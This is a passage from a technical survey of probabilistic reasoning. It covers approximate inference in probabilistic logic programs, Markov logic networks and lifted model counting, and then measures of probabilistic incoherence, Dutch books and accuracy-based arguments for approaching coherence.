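Scallop can save time by keeping only the k most probable proofs. In the ferry example with k = 1, it would keep the route through b and give the connection a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.748. The direct link would have a gradient of zero, so the network would learn nothing about it from this example. The error depends on the proofs Scallop leaves out, and choosing k doesn't bound it.

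The answers can also become incoherent. The most probable way for a to be disconnected from c is for neither the direct link nor the link from a to b to be present, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A reasoner who used only the most probable proof for each question would assign 0.72 to the connection and 0.18 to its negation. These sum to 0.90, so a bettor could buy tickets on both for 0.90 and gain 0.10 for certain.

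Removing facts from the program avoids this. Fierens and colleagues' program for classifying web pages was too large for exact inference, so they deleted every fact with a learned probability below 0.05. The smaller program gave less accurate probabilities, but it still defined a single distribution, so its exact answers were coherent.

Other systems estimate the gradient by sampling values for the hidden variables and running the program on them. On the leaf test, two sampling methods reached 0.80, almost as good as exact DPNL, while a third did no better than chance. A-NeSI trains a second neural network to predict the result of the inference. On eight-digit numbers it took at most 0.035 seconds per example, compared with 1.9 seconds for DPNL, but the error in its predictions has no guaranteed bound.

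DPNL can stop early and still give guaranteed bounds on the probability. Suppose it has settled the direct link and the link from b to c. A connection is certain in worlds with total probability 0.1 and impossible in worlds with total probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the answer lies between 0.1 and 0.91. Settling the last link gives the exact answer, 0.748. In training with four-digit numbers, accuracy stayed close to that of exact inference until the permitted error reached a factor of about 1.4, then collapsed.

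Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 is on speeding up the same calculations. According to Valentin and colleagues, KLAY evaluates circuits in parallel on graphics processors, Lobster compiles whole programs for them, and Dolphin divides the work between graphics processors and CPUs. Faster hardware helps with a given circuit, but the circuits still grow with the problem.

### What the modeller has to supply

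Coherence takes the modeller almost no work here, but the distribution is only as accurate as the program. For example, the random facts have to be independent, but a storm can stop several ferries at once, and then 0.748 is wrong even if the probability of each link is right.

The usual reply is to add the storm as another fact. Suppose a storm has probability 0.05 and stops both the a–b and b–c links. If the calm-weather probabilities are raised so that the links still run 80% and 90% of the time overall, the probability of a connection becomes 0.782. Cozman and Mauá explain that extra facts can express any Bayesian network over true-or-false statements, just as extra coins do in a weighted formula. Requiring the facts to be independent therefore doesn't limit which distributions over finitely many statements a program can express.

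Encoding dependencies with independent facts can enlarge the program. If each of 20 statements depends on all the earlier ones, the standard translation needs 2^20 − 1 facts, or about a million. Shared causes also connect parts of the formula that could otherwise be counted separately, and the modeller has to think of those causes. Sato's original definition allows any joint distribution over the facts, but someone still has to specify it. Neurosymbolic diffusion models (2025) instead learn how the hidden variables depend on each other.

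The closed list of rules is a more serious limitation. If a helicopter also flies from a to c and nobody has written a rule for it, the program treats that route as impossible. A modeller can add a catch-all fact for unknown causes. Fierens and colleagues gave every web page a 0.001 chance of belonging to each class for reasons other than its words and links, and estimated a further probability for each class from data. When they generated data from a known program about smoking, their learning method's estimates approached the true values as the number of examples grew. But the method fits only the probabilities of facts already in the program, and a person still had to write the rules.

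## Markov logic and counting over whole groups of objects

In a probabilistic logic program, the rules are strict and only the facts are uncertain, but many rules about people are only usually true. Markov logic lets a modeller write such rules in ordinary first-order logic and give each one a weight. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) defines the language and gives examples such as "smoking causes cancer" with weight 1.5 and "if two people are friends, either both smoke or neither does" with weight 1.1.

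### Rules with weights

A Markov logic network is a list of rules, each with a weight w. Together with a finite list of objects, it gives every world x the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(x) )

Here nᵢ(x) is the number of instances of rule i that are true in x, where an instance replaces the rule's variables with actual objects. Z is the sum of the exponential term over all worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each true instance of a rule with weight w multiplies a world's weight by e^w, like the factor of 9 in the earlier storm rule. A rule weight of 1.1 gives a factor of about 3.

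Worlds that break a rule become less probable but not impossible, so even contradictory rules define a coherent distribution. Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers to describe their university department in first-order logic and got an inconsistent set of 96 rules. In ordinary logic such a set implies every sentence, but with finite weights it gave usable probabilities.

Weights are hard to interpret. A weight is the log odds between a world where an instance of its rule is true and one where it is false, if nothing else changes. But rules usually share basic statements, so changing one instance changes others too, and a rule's weight alone doesn't determine the rule's probability.

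### Grounding and the normalizing sum

Grounding a network means writing out all its instances. With n objects, a property such as "x smokes" gives n basic statements, a relation such as "x is a friend of y" gives n², and a rule with v variables has n^v instances. For 1,000 people, smoking and friendship give 1,001,000 basic statements. The rule "friends of friends are friends" has three variables, so it has a billion instances. The department had only 2,707 objects, including people, courses and publications, but they gave 4,106,841 basic statements, even after Richardson and Domingos had ruled out nonsensical combinations such as a course that advises a student.

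Comparing two worlds is easy because Z cancels and only the numbers of true instances matter. But the probability of a sentence depends on Z, which has 2^1,001,000 terms for smoking and friendship among 1,000 people. The table method from the theory of counting doesn't help, because anyone can be a friend of anyone else and the treewidth is high. The method would need a table with 2^1000 rows, according to *Lifted generative learning of Markov logic networks* (Van Haaren, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2015).

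### Counting smokers instead of worlds

Lifted inference avoids grounding by treating interchangeable objects as a group. Take the rule "if x smokes and x is a friend of y, then y smokes", and suppose at first that it is strict. Friendship can be one-way, and people can be friends of themselves. The number of worlds that obey the rule can be found in three steps:

1. Choose which k of the n people smoke. There are C(n,k) ways to do this.
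2. Of the n² friendship statements, k(n − k) are about a smoker being a friend of a non-smoker. The rule makes all of these false.
3. The other n² − k(n − k) friendship statements can each be true or false.

The count is therefore

Σ C(n,k) · 2^(n² − k(n−k)), for k from 0 to n

For two people, the terms for zero, one and two smokers are each 16 (the one-smoker term is 2 × 8), so 48 of the 64 worlds obey the rule. In the remaining 16 worlds, exactly one person smokes and is a friend of the other person.

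If the rule has weight w, a smoker and a non-smoker contribute e^w to the sum if the first isn't a friend of the second and 1 if he is. Any other pair contributes e^w in both cases. This gives

Z = Σ C(n,k) · (1 + e^w)^(k(n−k)) · (2e^w)^(n² − k(n−k))

For 1,000 people, this sum has 1,001 terms. Van Haaren and colleagues get an equivalent formula from a first-order version of a d-DNNF circuit. A program compiles the circuit once and can then evaluate it for any weight and any number of people. They used it to learn the rule's weight from synthetic data on as many as 30,000 people, or about 900 million basic statements.

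### Two variables are easy, three can be hard

The general problem is weighted first-order model counting. Its input is a first-order sentence, a number of objects n, and two weights for each property or relation R, w(R) for each true statement and w̄(R) for each false one. The count is

Σ ∏ w(R)^(number of true R statements) · w̄(R)^(number of false R statements)

The sum runs over the worlds where the sentence is true, and the product runs over the properties and relations. Every statement about the same relation has the same weights, which keeps the objects interchangeable. The translation used for the storm rule also puts a Markov logic network in this form, adding a new relation with weight e^w for each weighted rule.

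Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues showed between 2011 and 2014 that this count takes time polynomial in n for any fixed sentence with at most two variables. The method sorts objects into types, such as smokers and non-smokers. Given the types, each pair of objects contributes a factor that depends only on their two types, so the program only has to sum over the possible numbers of objects of each type. With three variables, a rule can connect the friendships of x and y, y and z, and x and z, so the pairs no longer contribute separate factors.

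Sentences with "there exists" need a further trick, which *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014) describes. To count the worlds where everyone has a friend, one adds a property A that must be true of anyone who has a friend, with weight 1 when true and −1 when false. A person with a friend contributes a factor of 1. For a person without one, A can be true or false, and the two weights cancel. With n people, each person has 2^n − 1 possible non-empty sets of friends, so the count is (2^n − 1)^n. For three people, that is 343 of 512 worlds.

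Kuusisto and Lutz (2018), in *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic*, added one condition of the form "for each x there is exactly one y". Kuželka (2020), in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment With Counting Quantifiers*, allowed any number of conditions with "exactly k", "at least k" or "at most k". To require that each of n people has exactly one doctor, the method requires that each has at least one and that there are n patient–doctor pairs in total. It can enforce a total by treating a weight as an unknown. *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026) gives an example with three balls, each of which may be red. If "red" has weight u, the count is (1 + u)³ = 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³, and the coefficient of u², which is 3, is the number of worlds with exactly two red balls. Kuželka used these methods to count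 the ways ten people can each have exactly two friends when all friendships are mutual, and got the known answer, 286,884.

The guarantee does not extend to sentences with three variables. Beame and colleagues constructed a three-variable sentence whose count is complete for #P₁, the class of #P problems whose only input is a size n. Its worlds with n objects describe the runs of a machine that can simulate any machine for such problems, and each run appears n! times because the objects can be ordered in n! ways. A polynomial-time method for counting these worlds would therefore solve every #P₁ problem in polynomial time. For some other sentences with three or more variables, counting still takes only polynomial time.

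Recent work asks what one can add to two variables before the problem becomes hard. *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (2025) gives both new algorithms and new hardness proofs:

| Sentence | Time as the number of objects grows |
|---|---|
| Two variables, with or without "exactly k" | Polynomial |
| The same, with a relation that must be a linear order, free of cycles, or connected | Polynomial |
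| The same, with a linear order, its "next object" relation and one other "next object" relation | Polynomial |
| Two variables with two linear orders, or with two relations free of cycles | #P₁-hard |
| Some three-variable sentences | #P₁-complete |

Orders matter because many applications involve time series or sequences of events, as *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) points out. Days in a sequence aren't interchangeable, but a program can add them one at a time and keep track only of how many earlier days were of each type. *Faster Lifting for Ordered Domains with Predecessor Relations* (2025) speeds up the calculation for rules that connect an object to the one just before it.

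Polynomial time can still be slow. There are about 4 trillion ways to divide 100 objects among ten types, and the number of types grows quickly with the complexity of the rules. In earlier methods for "exactly k", the exponent of n grew exponentially with k. *Complexity of Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment* (Tóth and Kuželka, 2024) reduced this to quadratic growth. Beame and colleagues show that counting is #P-complete even with two variables if the sentence is part of the input instead of fixed. Lifted inference therefore suits a reasoner with very many objects but only a few rules.

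### Evidence about individuals

Lifted inference relies on objects being interchangeable, and evidence about particular objects can destroy this. Facts that each concern a single person cause little trouble. If a reasoner knows whether each of 300 people out of 1,000 smokes, the population divides into known smokers, known non-smokers and everyone else. The sum then runs over the number of smokers among the other 700.

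Evidence about pairs makes counting much harder. If the reasoner learns exactly who is a friend of whom, the strict rule becomes one clause for each friendship, such as "Alice doesn't smoke or Bob smokes". Counting the worlds that satisfy an arbitrary set of such clauses is #P-complete. Each person may have a different set of friends, so there may be no groups left to count. Van Haaren and colleagues note an exception for evidence with a simple pattern, such as "everyone in the first crew is a friend of everyone in the second".

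Counting can also become hard when individual facts have separate probabilities. Beame and colleagues consider the sentence "for all x and y, R(x) or S(x,y) or T(y)". Counting the weighted worlds where it is true takes polynomial time if all S statements have the same weight, but is #P-hard if each can have its own. They also describe Google's Knowledge Vault, which contained 1.6 billion facts extracted from the web, each with its own probability. A general reasoner's beliefs are probably more like Knowledge Vault than like a thousand interchangeable people, so the polynomial-time results would cover few of the questions it would face.

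### Sampling when lifting fails

Most applications therefore sample worlds. Richardson and Domingos used Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain method that changes one statement at a time, as Glauber dynamics does. Lowd and Domingos, in *Efficient Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, explain that Gibbs sampling becomes very slow when weights are large and can miss permitted worlds when rules are strict.

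MC-SAT, which Poon and Domingos, in *Sound and Efficient Inference with Probabilistic and Deterministic Dependencies*, introduced, can change many statements at once. If all the weights are positive, each step works as follows:

1. List the rule instances that are true in the current world.
2. Keep each one as a strict requirement with probability 1 − e^(−w). Strict rules are always kept, and a rule with factor 3 is kept two times out of three.
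3. Use a modified satisfiability solver to draw a random world that meets all these requirements, and move there.

Poon and Domingos report that MC-SAT greatly outperformed Gibbs sampling at matching duplicate records and classifying linked web pages. But MC-SAT is guaranteed to converge to the right distribution only if step 3 draws uniformly from all the worlds that meet the requirements. Beame and colleagues point out that implementations use a program called SampleSAT, which doesn't guarantee uniform draws, and that the resulting estimates can be highly inaccurate.

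Grounding also uses a lot of memory. Lowd and Domingos had more than 3 million ground clauses for a database of 1,295 citations. Poon, Domingos and Sumner reduce memory use in *A General Method for Reducing the Complexity of Relational Inference* by grounding a statement only when it might differ from its default value. In the university database, only 3,380 of the 4.1 million basic statements were true, so "false" is a good default.

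### Learning the weights

To fit a rule's weight to data, a program compares the number of true instances in the data with the number the model expects, and raises the weight if the data have more. The expected number depends on Z, so exact learning requires running inference again after every adjustment. Richardson and Domingos tried to estimate the expected number by Gibbs sampling, but the samples hadn't converged after 24 hours. They estimated that training would take between 20 and 400 days.

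They used pseudo-likelihood instead, which took 16 minutes. This method computes the probability of each basic statement's actual truth value given the actual values of all the others, then chooses the weights that maximize the product of these probabilities. Each probability depends on only two worlds, so Z cancels.

The volunteers' rules with learned weights predicted who advised whom better than the alternatives did. They scored 0.215 on the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.084 for the best purely logical method and 0.054 for the better of two purely statistical ones. But when Richardson and Domingos added refinements of these rules that a program had found automatically, the score fell to 0.011.

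During training, pseudo-likelihood considers each statement as if the truth of all the others were known, but when the model is used, many of them have to be inferred. Lowd and Domingos note that pseudo-likelihood can do badly when a question requires a long chain of inference.

Lifted inference makes exact learning possible for some networks. For the smoking rule and 1,000 people, the expected number of true instances is a sum of a million probabilities, but these take only two distinct values, one for pairs of different people and one for a person paired with themselves. Kuzelka and Kungurtsev (2019) proved in *Lifted Weight Learning of Markov Logic Networks Revisited* that exact learning takes time polynomial in the number of objects for all two-variable networks. Van Haaren and colleagues compared exact learning with pseudo-likelihood for 28 fixed sets of rules, using data about films,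 a university department and web pages. The weights from exact learning gave new data a higher probability in every case.

They also searched for rules that allow lifted inference and compared the results with those of two programs that could choose any rules. The restricted models made better predictions than the first program's models in 115 of 190 comparisons and worse ones in 62. Against the second program's models, they did better in 102 of 190 and worse in 76. These results suggest that requiring fast exact inference may reduce accuracy only a little on data of this kind. They don't show that simple rules describe the world better, since the unrestricted models had to use pseudo-likelihood weights.

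### The same weights in a larger group

A Markov logic network gives a coherent distribution for each list of objects, but the distributions for different lists can contradict each other. Take the smoking rule with a factor of 3 and consider the sentence "Alice and Bob have the same smoking habit". From the formula for Z, its probability is

- 0.60 if Alice and Bob are the only people,
- 0.68 in a group of five,
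- 0.93 in a group of ten,
- almost exactly 1 in a group of 100.

Each extra person adds instances of the rule, and as the number of people grows, nearly all the probability moves to the worlds where everyone smokes or nobody does. Van Haaren and colleagues note that the probability of an instance of a rule changes with the number of objects.

It can be reasonable to change a probability on learning how large a group is. But a reasoner that saves time by modelling only the people a question mentions can give the same sentence different probabilities depending on the question. It would price the sentence at 0.60 if asked only about Alice and Bob, and at 0.93 if the sentence were part of a question about ten people. A bettor could buy a ticket on the sentence at the first price, sell it back at the second, and gain 0.33 whether or not Alice or Bob smokes. Each model is coherent on its own, so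 checking either one for coherence would not reveal the problem.

The dependence on size also matters when a model learns from one group and makes predictions about another. Richardson and Domingos trained on four research areas of the department and tested on the fifth. Judging by the numbers of possible adviser pairs, the areas had between 28 and 74 people. They didn't measure how much this difference in size affected the predictions.

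One remedy is to use a single model for every question. If the number of people is unknown, Richardson and Domingos suggest giving each possible number a probability and averaging the answers. A reasoner who thinks the group is equally likely to have two or ten people would give the sentence about Alice and Bob a probability of about 0.76. This is coherent as long as the reasoner uses the same size probabilities for every question and updates them on new evidence. The method requires one count for each possible size, which is feasible if lifted inference works but otherwise takes a lot of computation.

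Another remedy is to choose rules whose probabilities don't depend on the size of the group. In 2018, Manfred Jaeger and Oliver Schulte studied such models, which they call projective. In a projective model, the probabilities for any ten people are the same whether or not the model also includes others. Sagar Malhotra and Luciano Serafini worked out in 2022 which two-variable Markov logic networks have this property.

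The smoking rule becomes projective if the modeller adds a second rule, "x smokes and y doesn't", with a factor of 1.5. Without the second rule, a smoker and a non-smoker contribute 1 + 3 = 4 to the sum, and any other pair contributes 3 + 3 = 6. The new rule raises the 4 to 6, so the friendships no longer make it more likely that everyone has the same habit. In a group of any size, Alice and Bob now have the same habit with probability 0.5, and if Alice smokes and is a friend of Bob, Bob smokes with probability 2/3.

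This limits what the model can express. Given everyone's smoking habits, friendships in this model are independent, so it can't represent the tendency of friends of friends to be friends. Other projective models can, by giving people hidden characteristics that make them likely to be friends. But no projective model that treats people as interchangeable can represent everyone having exactly one best friend. In a group of n people, Alice's best friend is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1, so the probability that it is Bob falls as the group grows. For the same reason, no such model can represent people having about five friends each in both a village and a city. A reasoner with beliefs like these has to fix the size of the group, or average over the possible sizes, before giving any probability about Alice and Bob.

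## How incoherence is measured and what harm it does

Any reasoner that takes shortcuts is likely to be somewhat incoherent. One reasoner's probabilities for a sentence and its negation might add up to 1.01 and another's to 1.9. Both pairs are incoherent, but most people would trust the first reasoner more. Researchers have proposed several measures to make that comparison exact.

### The largest guaranteed loss

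Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. For stated probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this is

max over bets b of [ min over worlds w of Σ bᵢ · (wᵢ − pᵢ) ], where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here wᵢ is 1 if sentence i is true in world w and 0 if not, and bᵢ is the number of tickets on sentence i that the bettor buys (negative if the bettor sells). Without the limit on the total stake, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

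In the bridge and ferry example (0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for "A and B"), a bettor with one ticket on each sentence wins at least 0.1. With a third of a ticket on each, the total stake is 1 and the guaranteed profit is 1/30.

The same number measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. They can be made coherent by changing each one by at most this number, and no smaller number is enough. Here the reasoner can lower the probabilities of A and B by 1/30 each and raise that of "A and B" by 1/30, which gives about 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233. These are coherent because they follow from putting weight 0.233 on the world where both A and B are true, 0.433 on the world where only A is true, and 0.333 on the world where only B is true.

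To see why the two numbers match, suppose some coherent assignment q is within d of every stated probability. If q were right, the bettor's average profit would be Σ bᵢ · (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most d because the stakes total at most 1. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so no bettor can guarantee more than d. In the example, the bets guarantee a profit of 1/30 and the repair changes no probability by more than 1/30, so no other bets can guarantee more and no other repair can have a smaller maximum change.

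The general proof treats betting as a game in which the bettor chooses bets, an opponent chooses a distribution over worlds, and the bettor receives the average profit under that distribution.

- If the bettor goes first, the opponent replies with the worst world for those bets, so the bettor gets the guaranteed profit.
- If the opponent goes first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the sentence whose price is furthest from the opponent's probability. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the nearest coherent assignment.

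The minimax theorem shows that the order makes no difference in games of this kind. Andrews and Sarkar give this proof. Dragonevskiy (2026) also gives it in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and traces the result to earlier work.

Rounding therefore does little harm. If a reasoner rounds coherent probabilities to two decimal places, each changes by at most 0.005, so no bettor can guarantee a profit of more than 0.005 per unit staked.

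### Measures that rank reasoners differently

The guaranteed-loss measure depends only on the worst conflict. A reasoner who gives 0.60 to both a sentence and its negation therefore scores as more incoherent than one who gives 0.55 to both sentences in each of ten unrelated pairs.

| Measure | One pair at 0.60 | Ten pairs at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change needed | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total change needed | 0.20 | 1.00 |
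| Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The first reasoner is more incoherent by the largest change but less incoherent by the other two measures. The total change also has a betting version, in which the bettor may stake up to 1 on each sentence instead of 1 overall. Dragonevskiy credits De Bona and Finger with showing that distance measures and Dutch book measures coincide, and Nico Potyka with studying a family of such measures.

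In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divide the sure loss by the amount that one side has to set aside to cover its bets. Suppose exactly one of three ferries will leave first. One reasoner gives each a probability of 0.40, for a total of 1.2, and another gives each 0.267, for a total of 0.8. A bettor sells the first reasoner a ticket on each ferry that pays 1 if that ferry leaves first, and buys the same three tickets from the second. Each reasoner is sure to lose 0.2, which is 0.2/3, or about 0.067, per unit staked. If each side must set aside the most it could lose on each ticket separately, which reasoner ranks as more incoherent depends on whose money we divide by. Dividing by the reasoner's money gives 0.2/1.2 = 0.17 for the first and 0.2/2.2 = 0.09 for the second. Dividing by the bettor's gives 0.2/1.8 = 0.11 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

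No measure has every property one might want. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, found that three requirements are incompatible:

- **Consistency.** The measure is zero for coherent probabilities and positive for incoherent ones.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change in a probability changes the measure only slightly.
- **Independence.** Removing a sentence that belongs to no minimal conflict leaves the measure unchanged. A minimal conflict is an incoherent set that becomes coherent when any one member is removed.

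The bridge and ferry example shows why. Suppose we add a fourth sentence, "neither is in service", with probability 0.2. It is coherent with any two of the other three, so the only minimal conflict is the original trio, and by independence the fourth sentence doesn't change the measure. Suppose we then gradually raise the probability of "A and B" from 0.2 to 0.3. The trio becomes coherent at 0.3, so by continuity the measure must fall to zero. But the trio then implies that "neither" has probability 0 rather than 0.2, so the four sentences are still incoherent and the measure must be positive.

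The guaranteed-loss measure gives up independence. In the original example, adding the fourth sentence raises it from 0.033 to 0.075.

### Incoherent probabilities are needlessly inaccurate

Incoherence also costs accuracy, even if nobody bets. A common way to score a set of probabilities is to add up the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. The repair improves the score in all four worlds:

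| World | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| Only A true | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| Only B true | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Neither true | 0.890 | 0.820 |

The score is the squared distance from the point given by the stated probabilities to the corner of the solid of coherent probabilities that represents the actual world. At the solid's nearest point to the stated point, the lines to the stated point and to any corner form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Moving to the nearest point therefore reduces the squared distance to every corner by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 3 × (1/30)², or about 0.003.

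De Finetti discovered that when probabilities are scored by squared error, every incoherent assignment does worse in every world than some coherent one, and no coherent assignment is outscored in every world by another. Joel Predd and colleagues extended this result in 2009 to all continuous strictly proper scores, which are scores that forecasters expect to do best on by stating their actual probabilities.

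The distance used to find the nearest coherent probabilities has to match the score. Suppose the reasoner above also gives an unrelated sentence probability 0.5. Moving it to 0.53 doesn't increase the largest change in any probability, so the repair is equally near by that measure. But if the sentence is false, the move adds about 0.03 to the squared error, which is more than the repair is guaranteed to remove.

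The guaranteed gain is small when the incoherence is small, because it depends on the square of the distance. If the conflict were a tenth as large, the gain would be a hundredth as large.

### Do partial steps help?

A reasoner who can't become fully coherent might still become less incoherent. De Bona and Staffel (2017) show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that certain ways of doing so always improve accuracy. One is to move straight towards the nearest coherent assignment, with distance defined to match the accuracy score. Under squared error, moving halfway brings three quarters of the gain that the full move guarantees.

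Other ways of becoming less incoherent can reduce accuracy. Suppose a reasoner gives heads and tails a probability of 0.2 each, then raises tails to 0.7. The guaranteed loss falls from 0.3 to 0.05, but if the coin lands heads, the squared error rises from 0.68 to 1.13.

Even the guaranteed path may not be the best one. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* uses an example from earlier work in which the reasoner with 0.2 on each side knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time. Halfway to the nearest coherent assignment, 0.5 for each, the reasoner has 0.35 on each side and an expected squared error of 0.545. The sensible repair is to keep heads at 0.2 and raise tails to 0.8. Halfway along that path, at 0.2 and 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.41. Both halfway points have the same guaranteed loss, 0.15 per unit staked.

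The nearest repair can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose the reasoner must choose between two options: one pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the other loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The second has the higher expected value, 4.6 compared with 3.8, and a reasoner who uses the original probability of 0.2 for heads will choose it. A reasoner who moves that probability towards 0.5 will switch to the worse option once the probability passes 1/3.

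Konek therefore proposes to measure practical harm by how far a reasoner's choices fall short of the best available, averaged over the two-option decisions the reasoner might face. These averages are strictly proper scores, so the accuracy theorem applies to them. For any incoherent reasoner, some coherent probabilities would lead to better choices on average in every world.

A single step towards coherence may still not improve both accuracy and decisions. De Bona and Staffel's result assumes that the score is convex, which excludes the spherical score, a strictly proper rule. Konek instead requires the scores for accuracy and for decisions to be similar enough. Squared error is similar enough to both the spherical and logarithmic scores, but they are not similar enough to each other. If a reasoner gives 0.9 to a sentence and 0.2 to its negation, no step towards coherence is guaranteed to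 improve both the spherical and logarithmic scores.

### Is the ideal worth approaching?

These results compare one set of probabilities with another but leave out the work of finding the better set. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) quotes a 1967 passage in which Leonard Savage raised this problem. A person would have to compute a remote digit of π to bet on it coherently, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox.

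One response is to weaken the ideal of coherence. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that reasoners decide for themselves which possibilities to recognise, so someone who hasn't computed the digit can treat all ten values as possible. Daniel Garber required coherence only for "and", "or" and "not", and Haim Gaifman restricted the deductions a reasoner has to follow. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that real uncertainty about mathematics needn't fit any of these weaker rules, and that none of the proposals explains how to make decisions. They also ask what would still distinguish coherence from incoherence if Hacking is right.

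I. J. Good responded by keeping the ideal but hiding some information from the reasoner. He imagined a statistician with an assistant, the "Stooge", who reports only part of what he knows. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply the idea to the sixth decimal of π. The Stooge draws a square inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and picks random points in the circle. He tells the statistician how many landed in "a certain region", but not that the region is a square. The square covers 2/π of the circle. After 10^16 points, the statistician can be over 99.9% sure that the region's share of the circle is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990, and the Stooge knows that this makes the sixth decimal a 2. The statistician stays coherent because, as far as he knows, the region could have any share. But someone has to find a suitable substitute question for each mathematical problem, and the statistician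 can't do it without using the facts that the Stooge must hide.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to accept incoherence and measure it. They show that an incoherent reasoner can still use parts of ordinary probability theory safely. Suppose the reasoner gives three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probability 0.3 each, then has to price a bet on the third outcome that is called off if the second occurs. The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, and adding this price to the others doesn't increase the rate of loss.

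A measure of incoherence doesn't show whether uncertainty about mathematics is sensible. If a far digit of π is 7, a reasoner who gives each possible value a probability of 10% has an incoherence of 0.9, because the probability of 7 would have to rise to 1 to be coherent. A reasoner who guesses 7 for no reason and is certain of it has an incoherence of zero.

Julia Staffel defends approximation more generally in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). According to Konek's summary, Staffel worries that if only perfect coherence brought any benefits, people who can't reach it would have no reason to get closer. She responds that some paths towards coherence steadily increase accuracy and reduce exposure to Dutch books, so getting closer is worthwhile even for people who never become fully coherent. Konek accepts this strategy but rejects exposure to Dutch books as a measure of practical value.

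Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that the ranking of incoherent reasoners can depend on chance. Suppose two people have incoherent beliefs about how biased a coin is, toss it once, and update in the same way. If it lands heads, the more incoherent person remains so, but if it lands tails, the order reverses. Neither person has reasoned better than the other in updating, so Babic doubts that the degree of incoherence measures how rational they are. The argument depends on Babic's choice to update without rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule for learning from evidence isn't defined for incoherent starting points, and they propose a condition that an extended rule should meet. Babic's objection concerns only the accuracy argument, and Babic finds the Dutch book argument compelling.

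Seidenfeld and colleagues show that a reasoner's incoherence almost surely shrinks to zero as observations accumulate, provided that it is confined to the starting probabilities and that the reasoner gives every possibility some weight and updates by Bayes' rule.

### What repair costs, and what exploitation costs

To follow Staffel's advice exactly, a reasoner has to find the nearest coherent assignment. This is at least as hard as checking coherence, since the probabilities are coherent exactly when their distance from that assignment is zero. In the worst case, the reasoner can't take even the first step along the straight line toward it, because they don't know the line's direction.

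The reasoner can also improve by repairing one conflict at a time. Dragonevskiy notes that squared error falls in every world whenever the reasoner moves to the nearest point of any closed convex set that contains all the worlds. The assignments that satisfy a single rule, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 1, form such a set. A reasoner who finds one violation among thousands of beliefs can therefore fix it and be sure of reducing its error, without knowing whether the rest are coherent. The fix may create a new conflict elsewhere, but it always reduces the squared distance to every coherent assignment. This result defends approximation better than the straight-line result does, because the reasoner only has to compute the repairs it makes.

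Computation limits bettors too, because confirming a Dutch book amounts to proving the probabilities incoherent. If a conflict is too hard for the reasoner to find, a bettor with the same computing power probably can't find it either.

This protection fails if the bettor designs the question. Suppose a bettor secretly picks two 300-digit primes, multiplies them, and asks for the last digit of the smaller one. It must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a sensible reasoner might give each a probability of 0.25. The bettor buys a ticket on the right digit and gains 0.75. The answer follows from arithmetic, so this is a Dutch book, and the bettor needed only one multiplication to set it up. To avoid it, the reasoner would have to factor a 600-digit number, and no fast way to do that on an ordinary computer is publicly known.

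Bettors can also find simple conflicts easily. Dragonevskiy considers bettors who combine only a few sentences at a time. For any fixed number of sentences, they can find their best bets in polynomial time, and the reasoner can run the same search before they do.

The reasoner can also defend against a Dutch book by buying tickets for less than the selling price. If the reasoner buys at d below each stated probability and sells at d above it, a Dutch book is impossible exactly when some coherent assignment is within d of every stated probability. The incoherence measure is therefore the smallest safe margin, which is 1/30 for the bridge and the ferry. For the primes it is 0.75, so the reasoner would have to charge the full payout of 1 for a ticket on the right digit, effectively declining to bet.

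### When a small incoherence becomes a large one

Small conflicts can add up along a chain of related sentences. Suppose a reasoner gives "the river will rise more than 200 cm" a probability of 0.90, "more than 199 cm" 0.89, and so on down to "more than 150 cm" at 0.40. Each sentence implies the next, so the probabilities should never fall along the chain. Any two neighbours are 0.005 from coherence, but a bettor who buys a ticket on 150 cm for 0.40 and sells one on 200 cm for 0.90 gains at least 0.50 on two tickets, or 0.25 per unit staked.

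Arguments with many steps behave similarly. Ernest Adams showed in 1975 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion, meaning one minus its probability, is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Dragonevskiy extends this to a reasoner who may exceed the limit by up to δ at each step. If each of n steps uses the previous conclusion and at most m further premises, each with uncertainty at most ε, then

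final uncertainty ≤ initial uncertainty + n · (m · ε + δ)

With 20 steps, one further premise per step and an uncertainty of 0.01 for every premise, a coherent reasoner's conclusion has a probability of at least 0.79. If δ is 0.005, this minimum falls to 0.69. The minimum falls by a fixed amount with each step, so after 200 such steps even a coherent reasoner's conclusion could have any probability.

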